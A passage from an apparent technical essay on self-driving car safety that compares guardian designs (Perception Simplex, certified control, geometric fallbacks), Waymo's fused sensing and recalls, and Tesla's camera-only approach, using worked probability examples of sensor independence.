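The early design also stopped for things beside the road. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) simulated an obstacle in the next lane that the driving policy had missed. The policy alone drove past it in all ten runs, but with Perception Simplex the car completed only one run in ten and stopped needlessly in the rest. In their new design, the guardian takes the lane lines from the policy. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for those in the next lane, and ignores obstacles elsewhere. With this design, the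 car completed seven runs in ten. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car hit it in every run with the policy alone and in none with either guardian.

Standards for safety-critical software forbid a safety layer from using unverified output of this kind. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, by which they mean that neither feeds into the other. This condition is weaker than requiring the two to fail independently. In their test, a single network produced both the lane lines and the object detections from the same images and lidar scans, so an unfamiliar scene could cause errors in both. If the policy overlooked the overturned truck and also misplaced the lane line, the guardian might assign the truck to the next lane and only release the accelerator. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the new design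 is riskier than the old one when both functions fail, and they treat that case as outside the guarantee.

### Certified control

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021), from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, argues that a conventional guardian with its own perception cannot be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent collisions across a wide range of conditions all at once. For example, a simple rule might brake when a tenth of the lidar points come from nearby objects, but a motorcycle may fill less than a tenth of the view. If engineers lower the threshold to catch the motorcycle, snowflakes will trigger the brakes. Software that distinguishes snow from obstacles solves this but is too complex to verify. The needless stops of Perception Simplex are consistent with this argument.

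Their design makes the main controller prove that its plan is safe. With each proposed action, the controller sends the guardian a certificate containing sensor readings chosen as evidence and, if needed, an interpretation of them. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller cannot invent them. Finding good evidence may take complex software, but checking it is easy, so only the checking code has to be verified.

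For driving straight ahead, the evidence is a set of lidar points. Each point shows that the line from the sensor to that point is clear. The guardian makes three checks:

- Distance: no point is closer than the car's stopping distance.
- Spread: the points reach both sides of the lane, and its top and bottom.
- Density: the gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set maximum.

If all three hold, no object taller and wider than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance. With the overturned truck in the lane, every pulse aimed at that part of the lane stops at the roof, so the controller has no suitable points to send. The certificate fails and the car brakes, whether or not the controller recognised the truck.

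This also changes what happens when the lidar itself fails. In Perception Simplex, a lidar that returns nothing detects no obstacles, so the guardian does not react unless something else reports the bad conditions. In certified control, missing points make the certificate fail. But the same rule causes trouble on an open road, because many of the points the guardian needs may not exist even when nothing is in the way. A laser mounted 2 metres up that passes 1 metre above the road at a distance of 96 metres does not reach the road until 192 metres, and lasers aimed level never reach it.

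Jackson and colleagues tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car with a 16-laser lidar. They dropped confetti in front of the car to simulate snow. The controller filtered out the confetti, and the guardian accepted the remaining points. They then altered the controller so that it also filtered out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. This left gaps in the evidence, so the guardian rejected the certificate.

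The guardian has 32 lines of code and the controller has 2,162, although most of the controller's lines are in general-purpose libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the code makes the checks correctly. They used an automated solver to confirm that the path is clear if the checks pass, for rows of up to 100 points. They do not report how many trials they ran or how often the guardian rejected a safe plan.

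Lane-following is harder because lane lines are a social convention, not a physical obstacle. *Certified Control*, an earlier version of the work by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, had the controller send the camera image and the lane lines it had found. The guardian checked that the lines were parallel and the right distance apart, then used standard image filters to check that they matched bright marks or edges in the image.

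On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the guardian detected several lane-detection errors, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also rejected correct lane lines when the paint had faded or queuing cars hid them. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which is too slow for a real car.

Both checks can still accept a band of sunlight on a concrete barrier as a lane line. Chow and colleagues added lidar points to the certificate to let the guardian check that the lines lay on the ground. In a test, they taped one line to the floor and the other to a raised platform, so that the pair looked like a normal lane in the camera image, and the guardian rejected it. However, the controller also determined where the ground was, and the guardian had to accept that position without checking it.

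Chow and colleagues think end-to-end policies fit their scheme poorly, because it assumes that the main controller can justify its actions. This may be less of a problem for obstacles than they suggest. The guardian does not rely on whatever assembles the certificate being correct, so a separate program could pick lidar points along the policy's planned path, though the car would still need a lidar.

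### A fallback that does not learn

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026), from Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, describes a system that uses several neural networks for normal perception and keeps a simple geometric lidar method, without machine learning, as a backup. This method groups lidar points into clusters and fits shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.

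Two monitors check the neural networks. A function monitor compares their outputs within a zone around the car whose size depends on speed and steering. An anomaly monitor, itself a neural network, flags camera images that differ from the training data. When it flags one, the car is meant to switch to the lidar method and either continue with restrictions or stop.

The researchers tested each monitor in a car park with a Volkswagen ID.3. In one test they stuck a poster of a car on a box in the road. The camera network classified it as a truck, the lidar network did not recognise a vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. In the other test, a person lay in the road. The anomaly monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and the car stopped. After the team retrained the perception network on the recording, the network recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

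These demonstrations did not include the switch to the lidar method, which Aslam and colleagues say they have yet to validate. The design also has a weakness that Perception Simplex avoids. The lidar method takes over only if the anomaly monitor raises an alarm, and in the tests that monitor used only a camera. If the monitor failed to flag a pale roof against a pale sky, and both neural networks missed the truck, the car would never use the lidar method, even though it might have detected the truck easily.

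### Emergency braking and Zoox

Many ordinary cars have a simple guardian, automatic emergency braking. A radar measures the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the system brakes when a collision is close. Chow and colleagues consider this insufficient for a self-driving car because the system may brake too late. Late braking still helps. If the car in the truck example started braking only 40 metres away, it would hit the truck at about 18 metres per second instead of 30, with less than two-fifths of the energy.

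Emergency braking has also failed in crashes that a guardian is meant to prevent. *Savvy* (Shoker, Yasmin and Esteves-Verissimo, 2024) summarises investigations of several crashes. In Florida in 2016, a Tesla drove under a lorry that was crossing the road, and its emergency braking did not activate. Tesla said that the camera had missed the white lorry against a bright sky, and that the radar had filtered it out as an overhead road sign to avoid false braking. In a fatal crash in China the same year, a Tesla hit a street sweeper. Its system acted only when the camera and the radar agreed. A radar that can brake only when the camera agrees is not an independent channel, because it cannot act when the camera misses an obstacle. A guardian also gives no protection when it is switched off, and Uber had disabled emergency braking on the test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

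Amazon's Zoox has a collision avoidance system separate from its main driving software. Separate software protects against a mistake in the main software, but it protects against a blinded sensor only if the system can still detect obstacles without that sensor.

Among the other makers, Mobileye describes separate sensing for its guardian's check on physical objects. Waymo's separate check comes after sensor fusion, and a guardian in a Tesla could use only cameras.

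### Limits of a small checker

A purely geometric guardian cannot detect the colour of a traffic light or determine who has right of way, so it could let the car run a red light as long as nothing solid was near the car's path. Moving traffic is also a problem, and the guarantee of Perception Simplex covers only objects that are stationary or moving away. The car in the truck example needs more than four seconds to stop from 30 metres per second, and in that time a vehicle crossing at 15 metres per second travels over 60 metres. To brake in time, the guardian would have to detect that vehicle far to the side and predict that it will not stop.

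Checking time, as well as physics, limits how small an object the checker can rule out. One setting that Chow and colleagues describe rules out objects wider than 3.5 centimetres at 3.7 metres, but only those wider than 90 centimetres at 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 mph. At that distance, it can rule out a car in the lane but not a motorcycle. A tighter setting requires more points and takes longer to check. No setting helps with a thin horizontal object, such as the arm of a car-park barrier, that lies between two rows of points. A guardian that measures only shape and size will also treat a paper bag like a rock.

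A radar guardian would keep more of its range in fog than a lidar guardian, but the proof for Perception Simplex depends on finely spaced lidar points, so it does not apply to radar. Bansal and colleagues leave combining several sensor types to future work.

The other limit is that these guardians can only brake. Stopping in the lane is usually better than hitting a truck, but it blocks the road and can cause a rear-end collision. A needless stop carries the same risk for no benefit. Synergistic Simplex tries to avoid stopping by sending the position of the missed obstacle to the main planner, which can replan once to get around it. The guardian checks the new plan and brakes if it is still unsafe. The end-to-end policy in the main experiments could not accept such instructions, so Bansal and colleagues tested the idea in another simulator with a conventional planner. The car got past the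 obstacle and finished its route in 29 of 39 runs.

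## All sensors fused first, then a check on the planned path

Waymo's cars carry cameras, lidar and radar, as Mobileye's driverless cars will, but Waymo combines the data from all three before its software decides what is on the road. The check comes later, on the car's planned path.

### One encoder for all the sensors

In its December 2025 post, Waymo describes three large neural networks that turn sensor data into a path. The Sensor Fusion Encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces a list of labeled objects, along with embeddings, which are sets of numbers that encode other details useful for driving. The Driving VLM, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, uses camera data to handle rare scenes that need reasoning. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, it can prompt the car to turn around. The World Decoder uses the output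 of both networks to predict what other road users will do, map the road and generate the car's path. Waymo trains smaller copies of these networks to run on the car.

To fuse the data, the software matches each lidar measurement to the camera pixels that show the same spot, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. This gives each object a precise position, but the sensors have to be well aligned. At 80 metres, a half-degree alignment error would put a lidar point 70 centimetres out of place. During training, errors in the decoder's output lead to corrections in the other two networks, so the encoder learns which details matter for driving.

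Waymo's system is therefore trained end to end, like Tesla's, but its parts have known jobs. Engineers can take a scene whose objects they know and check whether the encoder lists them all. This partly answers Shashua's objection that nobody can test the parts of a fused system separately. But the encoder combines data from all the sensors, so the test doesn't give a separate failure rate for each sensor that engineers could multiply together.

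Waymo has also tried a single network, a research model called EMMA that produced paths directly from camera images. Waymo's researchers reported that it had poor spatial reasoning and heavy computing requirements. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale.

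The validation layer then checks each path. In August 2026, Waymo described it as a separate, AI-based system that blocks any path that breaks a physical limit or traffic law or risks a collision. This is quite different from the simple, analysable checker of the simplex idea. Waymo does not explain how a system that uses machine learning enforces hard limits.

### Dolgov's argument for three kinds of sensor

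Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, defended the sensors in a talk at Y Combinator. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), he granted that people drive with eyes alone, and that cameras are a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly matching human drivers. But for a car meant to be much safer than a human driver, he said, weak sensing produces a safety curve that "flattens out way too early".

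A simple model shows what such a curve would look like:

failure rate = A/n + F

Here n is the amount of training data, A/n is the part of the failure rate that more data can remove, and F is the part from scenes where the sensors did not record the hazard. Suppose that A/n starts at 9 failures per 100,000 hours and F is 1, for a total of 10. Ten times the data lowers the total to 1.9, and a hundred times the data lowers it to about 1.1. After that, more data makes almost no difference. Nobody disputes that F exists for any set of sensors, but people disagree about whether F for cameras is too high for a robotaxi. The press reports of the talk give no figure for it.

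Dolgov gave examples instead. Electrek (2026) describes a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera showed almost nothing while the lidar clearly picked out a pedestrian at the roadside. Other clips showed people climbing over a concrete barrier onto a road at night and children chasing dogs across an unlit street. According to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*, a tree branch that the wipers could not shake off covered a camera lens on another Waymo car, which used its other sensors to drive itself back to the depot.

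The branch incident is a counterexample to Shashua's claim that a car with fused sensors must stop driving as soon as one of them fails. It is weaker evidence for lidar and radar, because the "other sensors" include the remaining cameras, and Waymo's Jaguars have 29 cameras in all. In Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, Dolgov also says that the different kinds of sensor are "not backups to each other", but they were working as backups on the way to the depot. Waymo's August post claims both redundancy and complementary strengths as benefits.

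None of these cases shows that the sensors need to be fused. The pedestrian in the dust was clear in the lidar data alone, so Mobileye's separate radar-lidar system could have detected them too. Thirumalai told Axios that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed, but he wasn't comparing fused sensors with separate ones.

### Why weak evidence adds up

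The argument for fusing early, before the software has decided what each sensor detected, is that several faint signals can together amount to a detection. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic:

odds after sensing = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Each L is the probability of a sensor's signal if a pedestrian is there, divided by its probability if not. Suppose the odds of a pedestrian at a given spot are 1 to 1,000 before any sensor reading, and each of three sensors returns a faint signal with L = 30.

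| Signals combined | Odds of a pedestrian | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| one | 30 to 1,000 | 3 per cent |
| two | 900 to 1,000 | 47 per cent |
| three | 27 to 1 | 96 per cent |

If each sensor had its own channel that reported a pedestrian only when the probability was above 50 per cent, no channel would report one. Two-out-of-three voting would not help, because it needs reports from at least two channels. Engineers could lower the threshold to 3 per cent, but then 97 per cent of the alarms at that level would be false.

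Multiplying the odds like this is correct only if the sensors' false signals are independent, so early fusion needs a form of independence too. Steam from a manhole can cause both a faint shape in the camera image and a faint lidar echo, and a network that treated these as separate evidence would count one cause twice. A network can learn to correct for such shared causes if they appear often enough in its training data.

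Dolgov's own example of faint evidence is a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. According to a summary of his March 2026 interview, *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo* (2026), the software detected the person from faint lidar reflections off their feet, under the bus. This shows that a learned system can use echoes too weak for a geometric rule, but the reflections came from one sensor, so a separate lidar channel with its own network could also use them.

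Fusion can also let misleading evidence from one sensor cancel good evidence from another. In the example of the overturned truck, suppose the lidar signal has L = 10,000, which raises the odds of an obstacle from 1:1,000 to 10:1. The camera shows what looks like open sky, and the network has learned that such a view is 30 times more likely when the lane is empty. The odds drop to 1:3, a probability of 25 per cent, and the car drives on. A separate lidar channel would have made the car brake. A real echo from a surface the size of a truck roof is probably far stronger, so these numbers exaggerate the danger. But the camera's evidence is still worthless in this scene, and the network can learn that only from similar scenes. If joint training has also neglected one of the sensors, as Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz warn it can, faint signals from that sensor will add little.

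### An independent check and independent sensing

A check can evaluate a plan independently of the driver while still relying on the driver's view of the road. Waymo's validation layer at least evaluates plans separately. But if it relies on the encoder's list of objects, it has the same weakness as the rule-based guard that reads the policy's own outputs, and cannot block a path through a truck that the encoder missed.

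How much this matters depends on how often the encoder misses hazards. The table continues the earlier example, in which a policy using cameras failed 100 times per million hours, half of them because it had not detected the hazard. All the numbers are invented, including the assumptions that the check misses 1 bad plan in 100, that fusion cuts undetected hazards tenfold, and that a check with its own sensing would catch nine in ten of those that remain.

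| Design | Hazards not detected | Bad plans | Failures left after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| cameras, check on the same picture | 50 | 50 | 50.5 |
| fused sensors, check on the same picture | 5 | 50 | 5.5 |
| fused sensors, check with its own sensing | 5 | 50 | 1 |

In this example, fusion brings most of the gain because it prevents misses that a check using the same picture cannot catch. Almost all the failures left in the second row are undetected hazards, so a stricter check on the plans would help very little. Only better sensing, either in the encoder or for the check, would reduce them.

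### What Waymo has disclosed

Several of Waymo's statements suggest the validation layer uses the fused picture. Waymo says the encoder's compact descriptions of objects and roads allow it to validate safety while the car is driving, and that the World Decoder, which generates the path, produces "signals for trajectory validation". According to the summary of Dolgov's interview, validation is one reason for keeping objects, roads and signs as an intermediate step. At least some of the layer's information therefore appears to come from the networks it is checking. Waymo calls the layer "independent" in the August post but does not say whether this means separate software, training data, computers or sensors.

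Waymo's safety report (2020) also listed "independent collision avoidance systems", which sound more like a separate channel. They scan the road immediately ahead and behind, and slow or stop the car if the primary system "does not detect or respond to objects" in the car's path. To react to objects the primary system has not detected, they must have some detection of their own. Waymo still lists these systems on its current technology page, but now says only that they act if the primary system "doesn't respond".

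Waymo doesn't say in either place which sensors the collision avoidance systems use, or whether those systems are part of the validation layer. They might have their own lidar or radar, or only separate software that runs on the shared sensors. Fox News reports that Waymo's newest computing hardware also has two systems, each able to run the full workload and take over if the other develops a fault. That protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake in software that both run.

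### What failed in Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recall filings with NHTSA show what can go wrong in a car that has every kind of sensor. On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo recalled the software on 672 cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), it said that such a collision could happen when four conditions held together:

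- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the surface where the car could drive.
- The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

The car had almost certainly detected the pole and misjudged what hitting it would do, because software can't score an object it hasn't detected. Waymo doesn't explain the score, but a car needs some such rating to drive over a paper bag without braking. The map also contributed. Waymo treats its maps as another input alongside the sensors, so a missing line on the map can affect the result much as a bad sensor reading can.

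The Munich guardian would probably have stopped the car, but Perception Simplex might not have, because the main software had apparently already detected the pole. Waymo does not mention its own collision avoidance systems in the filing, so it is unclear whether they were active or why they did not prevent the crash. The company had corrected the software and the map on every affected car by 6 June, without changing the sensors.

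The collisions with chains and gates are harder to explain. NHTSA opened an inquiry in May 2024 and cited seven of them, the earliest from December 2022. Waymo reported nine more, the last in December 2024. Nobody was hurt. The recall in May 2025 covered the software on 1,212 cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to how the car detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection" (ADS is the automated driving system). It is unclear from this wording whether the cars failed to detect the chains and gates or detected them and drove on.

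A chain, like the arm of a car-park barrier, can hang between two layers of lidar points, so a small lidar guardian might miss it too. Early fusion should work best on objects like this, because it can combine a thin line in the camera image with a few stray lidar points and perhaps a weak radar echo. Waymo's cars still hit sixteen such barriers in two years. Waymo told NHTSA that new software, which reached the whole fleet by 26 December 2024, "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions. The sensors stayed the same, so they must already have been recording enough information to avoid many of the collisions.

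Two other recalls concern mistakes after detection. In December 2023, a Waymo car touched a pickup truck that was being towed backwards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* attributes the contact to the software's incorrect prediction of how the truck would move. A check that relied on the same prediction would have approved the same path.

The other recall bears on Waymo's claim that it checks paths against traffic law. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus moved off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars had responded to the bus, so the problem was not simply a failure to detect it. Safety researcher Koopman wrote in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that cameras had recorded the problem dozens of times and that it continued after Waymo twice promised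 a fix. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December 2025, the same month it published its description of the validation layer. If the layer was running in those cars, it let through paths that broke a basic traffic rule.

The pole, chain and pickup recalls all concern Waymo's fifth-generation system. In February, Waymo (2026) announced the start of driverless operation with the sixth generation. This generation has new sensors but largely the same software, according to the summary of Dolgov's interview, so the new sensors alone would not remove errors of judgement like the one about the pole.

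## Cameras alone

In 2021 Tesla began removing sensors from its cars, and its driving policy now works almost entirely from eight cameras. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI team, described the policy in a 2026 conference talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, as a single end-to-end network that takes in five-megapixel video along with sound, navigation instructions and the car's speed and steering. It issues steering and acceleration commands 36 times a second. He estimates that thirty seconds of input comes to about two billion tokens, the small units of data that a network processes, and the network has to learn which of them matter for steering and acceleration.

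The policy also drives cars with nobody at the wheel. Teslarati's *Tesla exec hints at a wild fix for Robotaxi's biggest weather problem* (2026) lists San Antonio, added in November, as the eighth city with Tesla's unsupervised robotaxis, but Bloomberg's account of driverless services in late 2026 did not include Tesla.

### What Tesla removed

In 2016, Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving. That hardware included a front radar and, in most cars, twelve ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with pulses of sound. It never included lidar, which Musk dismissed in 2019 as "a fool's errand" (Carscoops, *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand*).

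In April 2021 Musk called radar one of the last "crutches" that Tesla wanted to give up, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Phases Out Radar Sensors, Shifts to Camera-Based Autopilot* (2021). From May, Tesla built the Model 3 and Model Y for North America without it. Tesla dropped radar from the Model S and Model X in 2022, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla's self-driving* (2025). The article also includes messages from May 2021 in which Musk justified the change by writing that cameras had become so good that radar added more noise than information.

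Tesla limited some Autopilot features while it was dropping radar. According to FenderBender's *Tesla Choosing Cameras over Radar* (2021), the cars without radar also lost NHTSA's check marks for four recommended safety technologies, including forward collision warning and automatic braking before a crash. Tesla later claimed that the camera-only cars did better at emergency braking for pedestrians, according to TechSpot's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles*.

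Other accounts are less favourable. The Washington Post, as summarised in InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*, reported that Musk overruled engineers who wanted to keep the radar, and that Tesla soon began disabling it in cars already on the road. Former employees, test drivers and safety officials told the paper that crashes and near misses then increased. These are recollections, some anonymous, and they do not compare crash rates before and after. Brad Templeton wrote in 2022 in 4brad's *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors* that Autopilot had not regained its earlier top speeds after a year, and that many owners complained of more frequent ghosts.

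Tesla began dropping the ultrasonic sensors in 2022. It replaced them with an occupancy network, which uses camera images to estimate which parts of the surrounding space are filled. According to Teslarati's *Tesla replaces ultrasonic sensors with Tesla Vision*, Tesla said this gave the car a longer sensing range and let it tell objects apart. At first, parking and summoning functions were limited or unavailable on cars without the sensors. Tesla's current support page lists automatic parking and summoning again.

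Other makers have dropped lidar without going as far. The Chinese carmaker XPeng left it off the P7+ saloon launched in late 2024, and Volvo removed it from the EX90 in 2025 after problems with its supplier. General Motors, by contrast, plans to combine cameras, radar and lidar in a system due in 2028. Playtech's *Fostul șef Tesla Autopilot critică dur strategia lui Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Sterling Anderson, GM's chief product officer and a former head of Tesla's Autopilot, described the camera-only approach as almost dogmatic.

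### People drive by sight

When someone at the conference asked Elluswamy why he was so sure that cameras were enough, he replied that many people in the room had driven there using their own eyes. Musk also argues that engineers designed roads for human drivers, so cameras can stand in for the eyes and a neural network for the brain.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work until 2022, argued that vision is necessary for driving, because a car has to read signs and lights, and that it should also be sufficient. Nearly everyone accepts that vision is necessary. 4brad disputes that it is sufficient, arguing that computers have far less processing power than a brain and that aircraft designers did not succeed by copying the flapping wings of birds.

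Even if a camera car matches a human driver, it still has to become much safer. The natural answer is that people crash because they are tired, drunk or distracted, and a computer never is. If a fraction s of human crashes comes from such lapses, a driver with the same eyesight and no lapses is safer by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

If s is 90 per cent, the factor is 10. To reach the factor of 1,000 that Shashua wants for a large robotaxi fleet, s would have to be 99.9 per cent, or the computer would also have to use its images better than an attentive person can. Eight cameras that together cover every direction at once would help it do that.

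### Understanding, not range

Elluswamy said of self-driving, "It's actually not a sensor problem. It's an AI problem." In his account, engineers in the late 2000s relied on extra sensors because their software could not extract enough information from images. He argues that software now can, so engineers no longer need the extra sensors.

Elluswamy's examples are scenes that are hard to interpret. In one, a car ahead turns slightly too sharply for a lane change, and the Tesla starts braking before that car skids into the barrier. In another, the Tesla has to choose between driving through a puddle and moving into the oncoming lane. The choice depends on whether another car is coming and how far ahead the Tesla can see. Lidar would measure distances in both scenes but would not make the decision. He also uses the puddle to argue against separate perception and planning modules, because the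 uncertainty in the images gets lost when one module passes a summary to the next.

In 2019, Karpathy called lidar a shortcut that "sidesteps the fundamental problem" of visual recognition, since it has trouble telling a plastic bag from a rubber tyre (InsideEVs, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Calls Lidar 'Fool's Errand,' Other Experts Agree*). This matters more for the primary than for a guardian, which can brake for the bag, though that means a needless stop.

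Waymo's recalls over the utility pole, the towed pickup and the school buses fit Elluswamy's claim, because those cars had every kind of sensor and apparently misjudged what they detected. A fair test for any crash would be to show the recorded images to an attentive person. If that person can spot the hazard in time, better software could have avoided the crash with the same cameras, but no software could have found a hazard that isn't visible in the images.

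Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, reports that Musk blamed hard-to-see pets for limiting the service after dark. This counts against the cameras only if the animals don't show up in the images at all.

### Sensor contention

Musk argues that extra sensors make a car less safe. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he wrote in August 2025, calling the problem sensor contention.

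A made-up example shows the force of this. Suppose the cameras miss 1 hazard in 1,000 and produce one ghost in 1,000 hours. An older radar misses 1 hazard in 100 and produces a ghost every 10 hours. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule | Misses per 1,000 hazards | Ghosts per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| cameras alone | 1 | 1 |
| brake if either reports a hazard | 0.01 | 101 |
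| brake only if both do | 11 | almost none |

Adding the radar makes the car either brake needlessly a hundred times as often or miss eleven times as many hazards. Tesla tried to limit such false alarms by filtering the radar and requiring both sensors to agree, and these measures appear to have contributed to the 2016 crashes in Florida and China.

If the radar is as good as the cameras, braking when either one reports a hazard gives 0.001 misses per 1,000 hazards and only 2 ghosts per 1,000 hours. Musk accepted something like this in his 2021 messages to Electrek, writing that cameras with high-resolution radar "would be better than pure vision", but he said that no such radar existed. According to the article, it did exist, and Waymo now uses six. So in 2021 Musk objected to the quality of the radar, while his 2025 post covers lidar and radar in general.

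He also said the post explained why Waymo's cars "can't drive on highways", but Waymo was already testing driverless cars on freeways with its own employees as passengers.

Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur quoted in the same article, replies to Musk that combining noisy sensors gives a better estimate than any one of them. That is true when both sensors measure the same thing, such as the distance to a truck. It is less obvious when the radar indicates a truck and the cameras show an empty road, because no average of the two makes sense. Resolving such a conflict requires a better rule for disagreements than the two in the table.

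### Fewer parts and more data

Karpathy's case against extra sensors, as 4brad summarises it, is mostly about engineering effort. Each type of sensor has its own supply chain and must be calibrated so that its data line up with the cameras. When suppliers change parts, the software has to change too. Processing lidar and radar also bloats the code and data pipelines and takes engineers' time away from vision. He predicted that other companies would eventually drop these sensors too.

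Cost matters more to a carmaker than to a robotaxi company. Templeton estimates that each part adds two to five times its own cost to a car's list price, so a $500 sensor would add $1,000 to $2,500. Jesse Levinson of Zoox told him that a robotaxi earns enough from constant use to cover the cost of the extra hardware, and that good sensor fusion can handle the noise. Templeton objected in 2022, before Tesla had any driverless service, that a simpler system is not a simplification if it doesn't yet work.

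Cheap cars also make a large fleet possible, and it records rare events. Elluswamy says Tesla's fleet can produce 500 years of driving data a day, or about 4.4 million hours. At that rate, the fleet would reach Shashua's target of 50 million hours in about eleven days. Most of that driving is uneventful, so Tesla trains on selected unusual clips, such as those showing a school bus or a crossing fire engine.

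However, people drive or supervise nearly all of these cars. Waymo argues that supervised miles cannot teach a system what it learns by driving with no human to catch its mistakes, according to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*. A company can also run a large fleet without dropping radar. Musk was already claiming that Tesla had 99 per cent of all such driving data when its cars still had radar, according to an interview in Swell AI's *Transcript for Elon Musk*.

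The safety curve A/n + F shows the tradeoff between data and hardware. More data shrinks A/n, while F is the failure rate from hazards that the sensors don't record. Suppose A/n starts at 9 failures per 100,000 hours, and a cheap camera fleet gathers 100 times the starting data while a more expensive fleet with lidar gathers 10 times. A/n then falls to 0.09 for the camera fleet and 0.9 for the lidar fleet. If F is 1 for cameras and 0.1 with lidar, the totals are nearly equal, at 1.09 and 1.0. If F for cameras is only 0.2, their total is 0.29, and the lidar fleet fails more than three times as often. The argument for data over sensors therefore depends on F being small for cameras.

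### How to test the claims

Nobody needs to test whether people can drive by sight. The more specific claims do make predictions that evidence could contradict:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar and radar add little that cameras don't record | how often each sensor works when the cameras fail | Do cameras, radar and lidar fail at the same moments? |
| Better software can recover what it needs from the images | NHTSA's low-visibility investigation, and checkers that use the same cameras | Can a guardian that uses the same cameras be independent? |
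| A sensor that disagrees makes the car worse | the same system with and without the extra sensor, under different rules | What the car does when the channels disagree |
| Cheaper cars and more data beat extra hardware | crash rates, driverless mileage and sensor prices | What extra sensors cost and what the driving record shows |

### The redundancy that remains

A camera-only car still has some redundancy. Neighbouring cameras have overlapping views, so if mud covers one lens, the others may still see part of its view. Video also gives the policy many chances to detect an object. A car approaching the overturned truck at 30 metres per second takes 2.3 seconds to get from 150 metres to 80, during which each forward camera records about 84 images at 36 frames a second. One blurred frame hardly matters. But if the network fails to recognise a pale roof against a pale sky, it will probably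 fail on all 84 images for the same reason, so the probability of missing the truck in every image can't be calculated by multiplying the miss probabilities for each one.

The occupancy network is the best camera-based way to detect the truck, because it can mark space as filled without identifying the object there. It still needs enough contrast in the images to work out the roof's shape. Elluswamy says the network that drives the car can also reconstruct the scene in three dimensions. Engineers can use this reconstruction to check how the network represents the scene, but an error inside the shared network may affect both the reconstruction and the plan.

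Water and dirt can affect several cameras at once, especially those behind the same windscreen. An empty robotaxi has nobody on board to notice a smeared windscreen. According to Teslarati, some robotaxis in Austin have washers on their side cameras, and Lars Moravy, who runs Tesla's vehicle engineering, has suggested using lasers to clear the glass in front of a camera. Tesla has not committed to the idea.

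Tesla's computer has two identical chips, which were meant to let one take over if the other failed. Like Waymo's paired computers, this arrangement protects only against a broken chip, and it may no longer do even that. UA.News' *Musk says Tesla will not install AI5 chip in cars* (2026) reports that the latest software appears to divide its work between the two chips. Tesla has not explained whether one chip could still stop the car safely if the other failed.

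Tesla describes automatic emergency braking as part of the same hardware and software system as its assisted driving. On a car without radar, the emergency braking therefore has to detect the truck with the same cameras that the assisted driving uses.

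## Do cameras, radar and lidar fail at the same moments?

Radar or lidar makes a camera-based car safer only if it detects hazards that the cameras miss. Mobileye's plan to test its two systems separately depends on this, and so does any guardian with its own sensor. The dependence factor c measures the tendency of two channels to fail together, and it is 1 if they do so only by chance.

### How c enters Mobileye's calculation

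Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues included c in their 2017 paper to avoid assuming perfect independence. They imagine three subsystems that each judge whether a proposed action, such as keeping the current speed, is safe. The car treats an action as safe if at least two subsystems do, and it brakes hard if no action passes. A safety-critical miss is a sensing mistake that leads the car to choose an unsafe action. A safety-critical ghost is a sensing mistake that makes the car brake hard when a safe action is available, which is dangerous at speed with another car close behind.

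Two subsystems A and B are "one side c-approximate independent" if

P(A and B both fail) ≤ c × P(A fails) × P(B fails)

The condition only sets an upper limit on how often the subsystems fail together, so two sensors that fail together less often than chance also meet it.

The vote misses a hazard when at least two of the three subsystems miss it. To bound the probability, add up the probabilities that camera and radar both miss, that camera and lidar both miss, and that radar and lidar both miss. The sum counts each double miss once and each triple miss three times, so it can be too high but never too low. If each subsystem misses with probability at most p, each of the three terms is at most cp², so

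P(the vote misses) ≤ 3cp²

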